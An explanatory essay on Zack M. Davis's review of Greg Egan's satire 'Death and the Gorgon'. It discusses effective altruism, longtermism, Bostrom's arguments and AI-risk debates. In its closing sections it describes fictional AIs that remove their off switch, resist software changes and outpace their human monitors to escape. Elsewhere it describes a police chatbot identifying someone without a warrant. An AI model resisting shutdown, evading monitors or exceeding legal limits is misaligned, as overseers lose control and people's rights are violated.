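# Zack M. Davis's "Comment on 'Death and the Gorgon'", a review of Greg Egan's satire

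## What happens in the story, and who is reviewing it?

Greg Egan's *Death and the Gorgon* is a crime novella in which a Colorado sheriff investigates the collapse of a vault full of frozen human heads. It appeared in the January/February 2024 issue of the American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction*. Egan is an Australian writer of mathematically demanding science fiction, and several of his best-known novels, including *Permutation City* (1994), have characters who exist as software. This story is set much closer to the present. Its villains run a charity called Optimized Giving, or OG, which plans for the next trillion years, and much of its comedy comes from a police chatbot. In January 2025 the critic Zack M. Davis reviewed it in *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, posted on LessWrong, a web forum that the story plainly satirizes.

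Both the story and the review assume some knowledge of effective altruism, longtermism, the rationalist community and cryonics. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Some effective altruists are longtermists, who think effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, since far more people may live then than live today. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, who try to reason without the usual cognitive biases. The encyclopedia entry *Rationalist community* lists probability, effective altruism and the danger from advanced AI among their common interests. The two groups overlap heavily. The New Atlantis, in *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, called them intertwined and described EA as "a transformational lifestyle" for many who take it up. The story's plot centers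 on cryonics, which means freezing a dead person's body or head in the hope of later revival.

### The vault and the lottery

The vault belongs to Vitrosophy, a cryonics company that bought a disused coal mine eleven years earlier and advertised the stability of the rock. When the ceiling collapses, it kills the night guard, Carl Hesse, who had taken the job because the cake shop he ran with his wife was short of money. It also breaks open the storage units and thaws 107 heads. Sheriff Beth Andersen goes in with the county medical examiner and her deputy, Ken Osgood. Ken's glasses connect him to Sherlock, a conversational assistant that the county is trying out for six months. Ken adores the assistant, while Beth puts up with it.

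Seismometers picked up no tremor before the collapse, and samples from the chamber contain no trace of explosives. Vitrosophy's chief technology officer, Gideon Figg, arrives with a court order to take the heads back, and tells Beth that a period of thawing will merely make revival harder. Figg has a tattoo of Stheno, the eldest of the three Gorgons, to remind himself that turning to stone "is really not the same as death." The believers in the story talk this way all the time, and by facing the Gorgon they mean dying on the understanding that someone will freeze you.

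Beth and her husband, Gary, don't object to revival in principle. Gary would happily wake up in a robot body if his memories and personality came through intact. But he thinks the current technology does far more damage to a brain than a stroke would. He says future software can't restore information that isn't there: "you can't autocorrect a few keystrokes into a million-word autobiography." He thinks the person who woke up would be a generic man of his background with a few of his traits, and he sees no reason to pay for that.

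Beth calls the next of kin, looking for anyone with a reason to destroy a particular head. Vitrosophy's full service costs half a million dollars, but she keeps hearing of people who got it free by winning a lottery that OG runs for the terminally ill. On her fifty-third call she reaches Angelo Caruso, who blames OG for the death of his son, Aden. According to Angelo, Aden won a place, then learned that he had three months to use it before it went to someone else, and killed himself. None of the other families has a similar story. Beth ends up with fifteen winners on her list, and one of them lived for almost two years after winning, so the deadline can't have been a general rule.

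Beth can't see why OG runs a lottery. The charity advertises that every dollar it spends has the greatest possible effect on humanity, and it offers academic fellowships on topics like "Minimizing Casualties [in Third Wave Interstellar Wars]." Freezing four randomly chosen people a year does nothing for that program. She asks Professor Dwyer of Tulane University, who has mostly studied how people leave extremist movements and is now writing a book about OG. Dwyer explains that OG expects something like 10<sup>56</sup> people to live in the future, and that it equates any delay in settling space with killing the people who will never exist as a result. Dwyer guesses that the lottery is public relations, a reply to critics who accuse the movement of eugenics and of widening inequality. But one of Dwyer's sources has told her that OG sometimes knows the winner before entries close.

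### What the prize pays for

In his last public post, written three weeks before the draw, Aden wrote of laying down his shield and handing his sword to the Gorgon. He signed it "Suesrep," which is "Perseus" backward. Beth has Sherlock watch the cryonics forums, and it finds a current lottery entrant, "Héritier," writing in nearly the same terms about showing courage to "earn that prize." Beth notices the word "earn," since people don't earn lottery prizes. Without the warrant the law requires, Sherlock then identifies Héritier as Anna Grasso, a woman in her early twenties in Austin, Texas, with advanced bladder cancer. Anna had tried to raise the money for cryonics online and got seven hundred dollars.

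Beth now suspects that OG picks its winners in advance and pushes them to die quickly. She flies to Texas on her own initiative and just misses Anna at her house. She follows her onto a train and then on foot through downtown Dallas, where a man in a plaid shirt seems to be following Anna too. Outside a bar, Anna looks through the window, stretches one last time and takes out a gun. Beth, who is unarmed, shouts at her to drop it. Anna bursts into tears, kneels on the sidewalk and asks, "How will I get to the future now?"

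The man in the plaid shirt is the useful lead. Linda Castillo, an FBI agent, knows him as an employee of a criminal syndicate. When Beth explains why she went to Texas, Castillo also finds Aden Caruso in the files. Police had questioned him about a shooting in Baltimore a couple of months before he died. Beth then sends Castillo her other fourteen names, and six of them are connected to unsolved shootings as witnesses or potential persons of interest. Including Aden, that makes seven out of fifteen.

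The two women infer from this that OG raises funds by selling contract killings and rewards the killers with places in the vault. The killers have no criminal record and no link to the victim, and they soon die. Beth remembers an interview with a Taliban commander who boasted of an endless supply of boys ready to blow themselves up because they believed they would go straight to paradise. She thinks OG found the same kind of recruit on internet forums. This would also explain the vault's collapse. Castillo thinks OG's killers struck the syndicate at least twice, and that they were already frozen heads by the time it identified them, so the only revenge left was to thaw them.

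All of it is conjecture, so Beth proposes to supply OG with an assassin of her own. Dwyer helps her borrow three dormant forum accounts from people who have quit the movement, and Sherlock starts posting from them in each owner's old style, but more fervently. All three personas claim to have fallen ill and enter the lottery. Two exist only as software. Ken volunteers to play the third, a video editor with liver cancer who posts as "DarkCardinal," and moves to Boston for the part. An OG psychologist interviews one of the software applicants by video and then interviews Ken. Later, a man calling himself Hermes comes to Ken's door and asks for proof of commitment. Ken, speaking lines that Sherlock feeds him, injects himself with what Hermes says is a hepatitis virus. The FBI later finds that it was saline. Hermes then names the target, a man due in Chicago in eight days, promises Ken the prize,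 and says the killing will make the future a fraction bigger. Police arrest Hermes on the spot.

Egan leaves some questions open at the end. The FBI expects its investigation to take another five or six years, thinks OG may have arranged as many as forty killings, and still has to prove that the cave-in was payback. Aden turns out never to have had cancer. He forged his test results to get into the lottery, and Beth and Ken can only guess why he then killed himself. They agree to write up Sherlock's failings for a criminology journal, and Beth has the last line, a joke about computers and omnipotence.

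### Where Davis's summary is looser than the text

Davis summarizes all of this in two short paragraphs, which are a fair guide to the plot but loose in places. Davis writes that "many" of the heads belonged to lottery winners, but Beth identifies fifteen out of 107, about one in seven. Fifteen is a minimum, because OG publishes no names and she depends on what relatives choose to tell her. Still, nothing in the story suggests that winners filled much of the vault.

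Davis also reports the syndicate's revenge as fact, while Egan leaves it as a well-supported theory. Davis makes a slightly more important slip later in the review, writing that real EA organizations "don't take money from the mob for facilitating contract killings," which implies that OG does. In the story, nobody learns who OG's customers are. The only syndicate that appears is a target of the killings, and Castillo doubts that it ordered any of them. The slip doesn't damage Davis's argument, but it makes OG sound more like an arm of organized crime than the charity in Egan's story, which went into the murder business for itself.

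### A critic from inside

Readers with no stake in the matter could tell whom Egan was satirizing. Bogi Takács (2024), in *AI tomorrow, or today?*, recommended the novella for its treatment of AI in policing and of "strange yet eerily familiar tech cults." Short SF Reviews, in *Death and the Gorgon by Greg Egan*, praised the mystery and thought the target was Silicon Valley futurists who expect technology and time to deliver utopia.

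Davis admits early on to belonging to the subculture Egan satirizes, one "that, unfortunately, I can't credibly claim not to be a part of." The rationalist community has blurry edges, and Davis could have avoided the admission by using a label like "rationalist-adjacent" or "EA-adjacent," as people who have drifted from the community's usual beliefs often do. Davis could also have argued that the funders, the AI-risk researchers and the various splinter groups are separate camps that "hate each other's guts." Davis mentions this defense but doesn't use it, because from Egan's perspective they are all the same crowd.

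Although Davis belongs to the subculture, Davis disclaims any allegiance to it, its leaders or its institutions, thinks they "absolutely" deserve satire, and recalls enjoying putting a similar caricature into one of Davis's own stories. Dwyer's line that people who leave OG are angry about "the hubris, the deception, and the waste of money" resonated with Davis. Davis also has an older grievance, that the EA brand absorbed the rationalism Davis cared about during the 2010s. Davis also says in passing that the corrupting force of money is "probably a big part of the explanation" for both EA's rise and its perversion.

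Davis had made these criticisms before 2025. In a footnote to the review, Davis apologizes for writing so much criticism of the movement recently, saying the subject is boring. An earlier essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019), carefully explains one part of the complaint. In its example, a coin is biased to land either heads two-thirds of the time or tails two-thirds of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter would have named those three flips however they landed, the odds are now 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads, a probability of about 0.89. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the seven unmentioned flips must have been tails, and the probability falls to about 0.06. The report is true in both cases, but a listener who is wrong about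 how the reporter chooses which flips to mention can be badly misled.

Davis then applies this to a community. In the example, three kinds of facts are equally common. Some seem to favor the local political faction, some seem to favor its rivals, and some favor nobody. People who report more than one rival fact for every three that favor the local faction lose friends and promotions. Davis scores public discussion by how evenly attention spreads over nine relevant facts, measured as entropy in bits. Full reporting scores 3.17. Rationalists who stay just inside the permitted ratio score 3.03, far better than the 2.58 of partisans who suppress every rival fact. But these rationalists still mislead the idealists who believed the community's claim to speak the truth regardless of the consequences.

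Davis warns that the model's assumptions are made up, and its numbers shouldn't be given much weight. The essay's diagnosis is more relevant to the review. In Egan's story, a few insiders run a crime and hide it from the believers, whereas Davis argues in the essay that no villain is needed, because ordinary social pressure distorts what well-meaning people say, including the respected ones. Having made that case for years, Davis was unlikely to object to satire of the movement, and quite likely to find that Egan's "doesn't quite hit the mark of explaining exactly why the group is bad."

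Davis argues that OG is a recognizable caricature of a real movement that has earned the mockery. But Davis also thinks the story mostly dismisses the movement's ideas without giving the reader a reason to reject them, and that ideas have to be judged on their merits.

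## What does Davis think the satire gets right, and what does it leave unargued?

Davis supports the comparison between OG and real EA by matching details of the story to real people, papers and websites. Professor Dwyer, for instance, looks to him like a version of Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the longtermist movement and became one of its harshest critics. Most of the matches fit the originals, but a few are looser than Davis suggests.

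### Climate change

When Beth points out that OG doesn't seem to spend anything on climate change, Dwyer replies that OG considers it "solved" and doesn't see it as a threat to humanity's existence. Davis says this is also true of real-world effective altruism (EA). The part about existential threats is roughly right. The philosopher Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, estimated in 2020 that climate change had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, compared with about 1 in 10 for AI. But a problem can rank low without being solved, and effective altruists do spend money on climate change. Founders Pledge, an EA-linked charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has run a climate fund since 2020, and Giving Green uses similar methods to choose climate charities.

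Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, explained the low ranking in an interview with the mathematical physicist John Baez, published in 2011, which a LessWrong member quoted in *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*. Yudkowsky compared a future in which 95% of species survive the century with one in which 80% do. He said that even a large chance of securing the better outcome can hardly compete with a tiny chance of preventing human extinction or the wrong sort of AI. The member accepted the principle but thought it was less clear in practice, because global warming affects human society and so has some effect on the risk of extinction too.

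### Delay as murder

OG's view that delay in settling space amounts to murder also has a real source. Davis calls Dwyer's account of it a "somewhat uncharitably phrased summary" of an argument by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives go unlived while humanity stays on Earth. He assumed that our supercluster of galaxies has 10<sup>13</sup> stars, that each can power 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. That is enough to simulate 10<sup>38</sup> people at a time. If each lives for about a century, roughly 10<sup>29</sup> lives go unlived for every second of delay. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also made an estimate for biological humans, which assumes ten billion people around each star and still gives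 more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives per second.

Bostrom calls this an opportunity cost, not murder, and most people see a large moral difference between killing someone and failing to bring someone into existence. But Egan makes a bigger change to the conclusion Bostrom draws from the numbers. Halfway through the paper, Bostrom says they seem to show that a utilitarian should speed up technology as much as possible, but then says that "the true lesson is a different one." He argues that utilitarians should care far more about whether humanity ever settles space than about when, so their priority should be to reduce existential risk.

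He says that lowering this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future lasted one billion years and were equally valuable throughout, making it one percentage point more likely would be worth 1% of that time, or ten million years. On the same assumptions, starting a year sooner would be worth about as much as lowering the risk by one in a billion. Any project that brought settlement forward by a year but raised the risk of extinction by more than that would do harm on balance.

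Egan does mention extinction. Dwyer says that OG's program starts "with not wiping ourselves out," and Anna believes in fending off a dozen existential risks. But Dwyer explains that the money goes toward leaving Earth sooner, and when Hermes recruits Ken, he promises a bigger future without mentioning safety. Effective altruists tend to have the opposite emphasis. According to *astronomical waste*, an entry in the EA Forum's reference pages, writers who use Bostrom's phrase to argue for longtermism usually mean the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly. Davis mentions Bostrom's real conclusion in a footnote, but only to explain why the subculture worries more about AI than about aliens. It would have been a better objection to Dwyer's summary, which covers only the first half of the paper, before Bostrom changes direction.

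Correcting the summary wouldn't make OG any less dangerous, though. On Bostrom's more conservative figure, a year's delay loses about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> lives, so a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction is worth about as many lives. Hermes could have persuaded Ken just as well by telling him that the killing would make the future slightly safer. Bostrom doesn't endorse killing anybody, and he says that people who combine utilitarianism with other moral principles may reach different conclusions. But someone who relied only on multiplication would struggle to explain why Ken shouldn't shoot the man in Chicago.

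### Numbers plucked out of the air

Egan's narrator complains that people on the forums Anna reads put numbers on implausible scenarios and then treat the results as "an unimpeachable basis for action." Davis thinks one could quibble with this description of subjective probability (expressing a degree of belief as a number), but that anybody can tell which website Egan means.

A 2011 LessWrong thread, *What To Do*, has a good example of the habit. Yudkowsky had recently said that the odds of badly designed AI wiping out humanity were easily above 10%. One reader asked for calculations to support even 1%. Another replied with a chain of four claims: people will eventually build an AI that can modify itself, it will improve until nobody can predict its actions, nobody will be able to contain it, and it will then be able to wipe out humanity if it "wanted" to. This second reader found it hard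 to imagine a rational person getting a total below 12%, provided that civilization lasts long enough. But they gave no figure for any of the four claims and admitted that some of their estimates changed from day to day. Such totals are very sensitive to the inputs, since four steps at 60% each come to 13% and four at 30% each come to less than 1%.

So Egan has a point about where the numbers come from, but he is less fair about how readers receive them. People in the same thread questioned Yudkowsky's figure and wished he had put a date on it. LessWrong also has a name for the underlying difficulty, Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky coined. A stranger promises you a reward so enormous that, even if you think the promise is almost certainly false, handing over your wallet has the higher expected value. A contributor to *People neglect small probability events*, another LessWrong discussion,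 complained that nobody had a rational way to reject such arguments, and that many people were reluctant to accept them without more evidence. Anna's forums, with their "credulous consensus," don't seem to have members who raise such doubts.

### Murder and FTX

Davis reads the murder plot as a comment on "ends-justify-the-means thinking" within EA, with FTX as the real case in mind. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who said he wanted to get rich to give the money away. A foundation he funded had promised more than $100 million in grants, mostly to longtermist projects, before FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

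Davis wrongly calls FTX "the largest financial fraud in history." The judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried put the losses of customers, investors and lenders at about $11 billion. Bernard Madoff's clients lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of the money they had put in, and their account statements showed about $65 billion. Prosecutors described FTX as one of the biggest financial frauds in American history, which is enough for Davis's argument.

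The trial itself provides better evidence for Davis's reading. Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think that rules against lying and stealing could be justified on utilitarian grounds. Egan's villains reason in much the same way, so FTX is a fair parallel for their thinking. It is a weaker parallel for the institution, because Bankman-Fried committed the fraud at his own company and then gave money to charities, whereas in the story the charity itself arranges the killings. Davis addresses part of this difference by noting that FTX's beneficiaries didn't know about the fraud, and that OG's ordinary believers presumably don't know about the murders. But somebody at OG does know, and Davis offers no real EA organization that resembles OG in this respect.

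### Ridicule without reasons

Davis's main objection concerns a passage in which Beth reads the posts Anna wrote as a teenager. The narrator lists three ideas Anna found on the forums: superintelligent AIs conquering the world, the universe turning out to be a simulation, and aliens annihilating humanity because it didn't colonize the galaxy in time. The narrator says these may be "stale clichés from fifty-year-old science fiction," but that a bright teenager could have had fun picking them apart. Instead, Anna gave in to peer pressure, solemn talk about trillions of deaths averted, and slogans of the form "X is the mind-killer."

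Davis agrees that peer pressure can shape what people in a group believe, and that a group can praise skepticism and still fall into groupthink. LessWrong has a slogan about this, "Every cause wants to be a cult." But Davis objects that the satire doesn't show what is wrong with the ideas themselves. An idea isn't false because science fiction writers used it first, as Egan, who writes science fiction, should know. Saying that a clever teenager could find a flaw doesn't show what the flaw is. The narrator explains how Anna came to believe these things, but people can come to believe true things through peer pressure too, so the explanation counts against the forums only if the reader already thinks the ideas are silly.

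The line about a simulated universe is probably a reference to another Bostrom paper. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three things is true:

- humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with vastly more computing power than we have;
- posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history;
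- we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The simulation argument estimates the share of people who live in simulations. Let p be the share of civilizations that ever run simulations of their ancestors, and N the average number that each of those civilizations runs. There are then pN simulated histories for every real one, so if each history contains about as many people as any other, the share of people who are simulated is pN/(pN + 1). For example, if only one civilization in a hundred runs simulations (p = 0.01) and each of those runs a thousand (N = 1,000), then pN is 10, and 10/11 of all people are simulated. When N is large, the share is small only if p is tiny, which means that almost every civilization either dies out before it can run simulations or isn't interested in running them. The argument also assumes that a computer simulation of a person can be conscious, and that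 you should reason as if you were picked at random from everybody whose experiences are like yours.

So a person can accept all of this without believing that the universe is a simulation, and Egan's phrase leaves that out. Egan also had plenty of objections to choose from. Bostrom's page, *The Simulation Argument*, collects papers criticizing the argument along with some of his replies. One obvious difficulty is that we estimate N from the physics we observe, and if we live in a simulation, we may be unable to infer anything from that physics about the computers running it. Egan could have given Beth an objection like this in a sentence or two.

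Davis connects the line about aliens with work by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors on "grabby" aliens, civilizations that expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy, and stop new civilizations from arising there. Hanson and his co-authors explain why we don't see any by a selection effect, meaning that the conditions needed for anyone to observe something also bias what they observe. Suppose such a civilization starts a billion light-years away and spreads at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light takes a billion years to reach us and its ships take about 1.11 billion. We could see it for only about 110 million years before it arrived, and after that nobody like us would evolve here. At half the speed of light, we could see it for a billion years. So if these civilizations spread fast, most observers will see none, even if the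 aliens are common.

Hanson and his co-authors estimated that our descendants, if they expand, might meet such aliens in 200 million to two billion years, so being late to settle the galaxy is a minor concern in this work. Davis says that people in the subculture don't particularly worry about losing galaxies to aliens. Of the three ideas that Egan's narrator mocks, AI is the one they do worry about, and Davis finds the mockery of it hardest to understand given what Egan has written elsewhere.

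### The rope

In a footnote, Davis considers a defense of Egan. Counterarguments take up space and don't advance a plot, so perhaps a satire should mock the movement's grandiosity and leave its ideas to other writers. Davis accepts this up to a point, but thinks leaving the ideas unanswered is a mistake if Egan wants to persuade readers that they don't deserve consideration at all. The defense is weaker than Davis allows, because Egan finds room for argument when he wants to. Gary's case against cryonics takes one bedtime conversation and gives the reader a real reason to doubt the practice.

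Davis acknowledges that the story makes a more serious argument earlier on. Beth tells Dwyer that when she was six or seven, she learned that nothing travels faster than light and decided she could beat the limit by swinging a very long rope around her head. Within weeks, before a physics teacher explained why no part of the rope could go that fast, she saw that anyone who thinks they can control a rope a million miles long is fooling themselves. OG's belief that it can control how much happiness there will be over the next trillion years seems to her like the same mistake. Davis calls this argument substantive. Even if the future is enormous, it would be surprising if a charity today could do much about it, and vivid stories about the stakes don't show that it can.

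One reader of the review took the comparison further. On this reading, Beth is saying that the danger from AI is too far off for anyone now to influence, not that there is none. Likewise, the simulation argument and the alien hypothesis may be true but no help in deciding what to do. This works well for simulations and aliens, but it is more charitable to Egan than his text justifies, since his narrator calls the existential risks "equally unlikely" and the fellowship papers "nonsense."

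Beth's rope analogy works less well for extinction. Longtermists answer that you don't need to control the far future to protect it. Ord argues that humanity today is much like Adam in the Garden of Eden, because a vast number of descendants depend on him. Adam doesn't know what they will do and couldn't steer them if he tried, but he can avoid getting himself killed. In Beth's terms, someone who can't control the far end of the rope can still cut it near the hand. Preventing a disaster that could happen in the next few decades is an ordinary short-range task, however long the effects would last.

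A version of Beth's objection survives this answer. Preventing a disaster now is worth astronomical sums only if humanity then lasts for an astronomically long time. If the risk of extinction stays at 10% per century, humanity can expect to last about nine more centuries after getting through this one. At 1% it can expect about 99, which is still far short of a trillion years. To get Bostrom's numbers, the risk has to fall almost to zero and stay there for millions of centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed this objection in detail. Longtermists can reply that humanity will be much safer once it has spread to many planets or learned to manage its technology. They may be right, but this is the kind of confident claim about the distant future that Beth was laughing at, and her argument about her child's rope is better than Davis suggests in his footnote.

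### What Egan said in 2011

In April 2011, thirteen years before the story appeared, Baez wrote on his blog about whether he should work on environmental problems or on AI. Somebody posting as Greg Egan argued with Yudkowsky in the comments. A participant in *What To Do* took the commenter to be "presumably the real" Egan, and the views are consistent with Egan's.

The commenter accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of contriving probabilities for "immensely unlikely scenarios" and adjusting them until their own projects came out ahead of everything else. This resembles the complaint about Anna's forums, but this one includes a reason. If the stakes are large enough, someone who can choose the probability can get any answer. A project that might save 10<sup>20</sup> lives would save 100,000 people on average if its chance of success were one in 10<sup>15</sup>, but 100 if the chance were one in 10<sup>18</sup>,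 and nobody could use evidence to tell these two guesses apart. Baez made a similar point, calling this kind of multiplication a highly unstable way to make decisions.

Yudkowsky denied that he argued this way. He put the danger from AI above 10%, and said that if someone could show it was under 1%, he would set the subject aside until more realistic risks had been handled. That is a fair answer to a charge about tiny probabilities, though he had invited the charge by using that phrase in his interview with Baez. The dispute is therefore about whether the probability is tiny, and the commenter offered very little on that question. He said that Yudkowsky's arguments about AI were all appeals to intuition, "as indeed are the counter-arguments." He added that nobody could prove Yudkowsky's probabilities wrong, but that an almost limitless number of people think their ideas are earth-shatteringly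 important, and the rest of us don't have to spend our lives refuting them.

This is a decent reason not to donate. Egan gave a more practical one when a LessWrong member asked him how he would give away $100,000. He said he would look for a project in tropical medicine and otherwise choose Médecins Sans Frontières, since that amount would make a negligible difference to how AI turned out. But if the arguments on both sides come down to intuition, so does the commenter's own view that the scenarios are immensely unlikely, and a teenager who finds Yudkowsky's intuitions more convincing hasn't obviously been duped. The comments partly supply what Davis found missing on probability and charity. They don't address simulations or aliens, and they support Egan's decision to ignore the believers much more than the story's contempt for them.

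## Why does a writer of stories about powerful software minds mock the fear of them?

*Death and the Gorgon* ends with Beth joking about the struggle to make computers good enough to help catch "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent." "They" presumably means the computers, since the joke is that they are barely competent. The joke makes belief in powerful AI the mark of a fool. In *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, Davis calls this "an odd take" from Egan, who has written several novels in which software minds carry out engineering on an astronomical scale.

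Davis argues from Egan's own fiction. In the short stories *Steve Fever* (2007) and *Crystal Nights* (2008), artificial minds have goals that conflict with their makers' goals. In the novel *Diaspora* (1997), communities of software people live 800 times as fast as humans with biological bodies, whom the novel calls fleshers. One of our days gives them more than two years to think. They are peaceful, but Davis says they "surely could have glassed the fleshers in a war" if they had wanted to. Davis concludes that anyone who accepts that an AI could be at odds with its makers and have a large advantage over them should find AI conquest plausible. Davis compares it to empires conquering other countries and to humans dominating other animals.

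Davis also appeals to experts. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett, who disagreed deeply about consciousness. Davis concedes that drafting and circulating the statement was "arguably cult activity," because the center's director came to the subject partly through an effective altruist careers charity, but it is hard to call all the signatories dupes. The statement gives no probability, and eminent people can be wrong. But Davis only needs the idea to be credible, and the list of signatories is good evidence that it is.

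The argument rests on two assumptions, which Davis admits in footnotes. One is that Beth speaks for Egan here, though characters don't generally speak for their authors. Davis is almost certainly right about Beth. In Russell Blackford's *Aurealis* interview (2009), Egan described a scenario in which an AI rewrites itself to become cleverer, and so gets better at rewriting itself, until it is "so intelligent that it is effectively omnipotent." He granted that this doesn't obviously violate physics or logic, but said that people who think it overwhelmingly likely "are waving their hands at close to the speed of light."

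Davis also assumes that "omnipotent" is an exaggeration for "really powerful," and the interview makes that more doubtful. Egan was attacking a specific prediction about runaway self-improvement, and someone can consistently expect powerful software minds and think this prediction is silly. But people who fear extinction don't need to assume an omnipotent AI, only one that can defeat humanity, so Beth's joke refutes a stronger claim than most of them make.

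### The stories Davis cites

Both short stories already contain the mockery that puzzles Davis. In *Steve Fever*, the scientist Steve Hasluck is dying of cancer and programs swarms of medical nanomachines to do no harm to their hosts and to save his life or, failing that, bring him back from the dead. After he burns to death in a car crash, the swarms escape from the laboratory, learn to reproduce, remove their own off switch and resist attempts to change their software. When they need human help, they infect people with compulsions. Millions die in the crisis that follows, some because the government bombs farms. Thirty years later, nobody has found a way to stop the machines.

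Davis slightly misdescribes this story, because the machines aren't at odds with their creator. They are doing what he asked, and everyone else suffers for it. That makes the story even more useful to Davis, since researchers who worry about AI have long warned of machines that pursue a goal too literally and resist shutdown because it would keep them from finishing it. But Egan also explains why the swarms thought they could raise the dead. They had read the websites of people who believed that self-modifying software could make itself smarter and smarter "until nothing was beyond its reach." The swarms try this and find that many tasks are still beyond them. They are stubborn and numerous enough to be dangerous, but also ridiculous for believing what they read on the internet, much as Anna did.

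*Crystal Nights* is closer to the scenario Davis has in mind. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, owns an extraordinarily fast processor and uses it to evolve intelligent creatures called Phites inside a simulated world. He erases millions of them along the way. He thinks he is in "a race to decide between Godhood and enslavement," and wants the Phites as allies who will eventually make him immortal. The AI researcher he most wants to hire turns him down, appalled by the suffering his method would cause. She jokes that the modern version of Pascal's wager is to suck up to as many transhumanists as possible in case one of them becomes God. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging and death.)

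Cliff finally lets the Phites run experiments in the real world. In one day they go from learning how atoms bond to matching human knowledge of particle physics. Then they create a small universe of their own and escape into it, taking their hardware with them and leaving Cliff with burns over 60% of his body. One reviewer quoted in *BSFA nominee* (2009), a page from the British Science Fiction Association's magazine Vector, read the work as a Frankenstein story in which the computer beings find "a third way," and cheered for them.

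The Phites win because they think fast and because their physicists outnumber Cliff's by about a thousand to one, so the automated monitors and human experts can't keep up. Egan gives them no mysterious kind of intelligence, and one of Cliff's employees guesses afterward that they were only forty or fifty years ahead of human physics. They happen to want to leave, but if they had wanted San Francisco, it's hard to see how Cliff could have stopped them. Davis could have made much more of this story.

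Egan has two answers to the charge of inconsistency. He told Blackford that writers of science fiction make "choices that let them tell the story they want to tell," which isn't the same as making predictions. And the software minds in his fiction mostly come from humans. In remarks reported in io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that when he writes about conscious software in the near future, it is usually a direct copy of a human mind, so people are migrating out of their bodies rather than creating a new form of intelligence from scratch. The software people of *Diaspora* also have human ancestors and a human history, which might explain why they leave the fleshers alone. An AI that a company had trained might have no such ties.

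Egan worries mainly about what we might do to artificial minds. In Marisa O'Keeffe's *noise! interview* (1998), he was fairly sure that conscious software would exist in his lifetime, and feared that we might make it suffer before we knew it was conscious. He said it would be a horrible irony if we replaced animal experiments with computer simulations that felt as much pain as a lab rat. He repeated the worry in the interview io9 reported, and hoped that people would "proceed slowly and carefully." Many people at LessWrong would fully agree. But in *Crystal Nights* Cliff is the menace, and someone who reads the story that way can find it odd to worry about his safety.

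### The Amiga and the iMac

Egan's main reason for doubting superintelligence is an analogy with Turing completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. Roughly, it only has to read and write symbols in its memory and choose its next step according to what it has read. Egan told Blackford that, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time.

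Egan suspects that humans crossed a threshold when they mastered abstract reasoning, and that no other mind can have a fundamentally better set of tools. On this view, aliens with a billion years of history might think faster and know far more, but with enough patience and "a very large notebook," we could still understand whatever they told us. Davis notes that an aside in Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) mentions a fictional result that, apart from speed and memory, nothing ranks above general intelligence of the human type.

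Blackford posted this passage on his blog, in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), and invited readers to discuss it. One reader pointed out that two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, could run on the same hardware although Rybka was about 400 Elo points stronger. By the standard Elo formula, that advantage gives an expected score of about 91%. So two systems can share the same basic tools and still use them with very different skill. Another reader doubted that human working memory could hold enough to grasp some complex relationships. A notebook helps with storage, but you could follow an alien's reasoning in it line by line and still not see why it worked.

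A third objection, that earthworms also have neurons but can't understand us, is weaker because Egan can reply that earthworms never crossed the threshold. But he can't say much about where the threshold is or how he knows there isn't another above it, and "suspect" is his own word for how sure he is.

A LessWrong commenter replied in 2011 that even if Egan is right, AIs could still be millions of times faster than humans, copy themselves in huge numbers, coordinate far better than people can, and match the best performance ever seen in every field. The commenter added that economic growth changed enormously during the Industrial Revolution while human brains stayed the same. Other readers of Egan's interview argued from history that the peoples of Hispaniola and Mexico had the same kind of minds as the Spanish and could have understood steel and gunpowder given time, but didn't get that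 time.

This reply is right about conquest. Turing completeness doesn't depend on speed. A calculation that takes one machine a day would take a machine a million times slower about 2,700 years, and the two are still equivalent in Egan's sense. Egan himself makes an exception for responding to outside events in real time, and that exception covers conquest, because wars, markets and police work all consist of such events. The analogy does count against the idea of minds we could never understand, and so against Beth's "omnipotent" computers, but it doesn't rule out danger from minds that are merely much faster and more numerous than ours, like the Phites. The reply doesn't show that such minds are coming soon or that they would be hostile.

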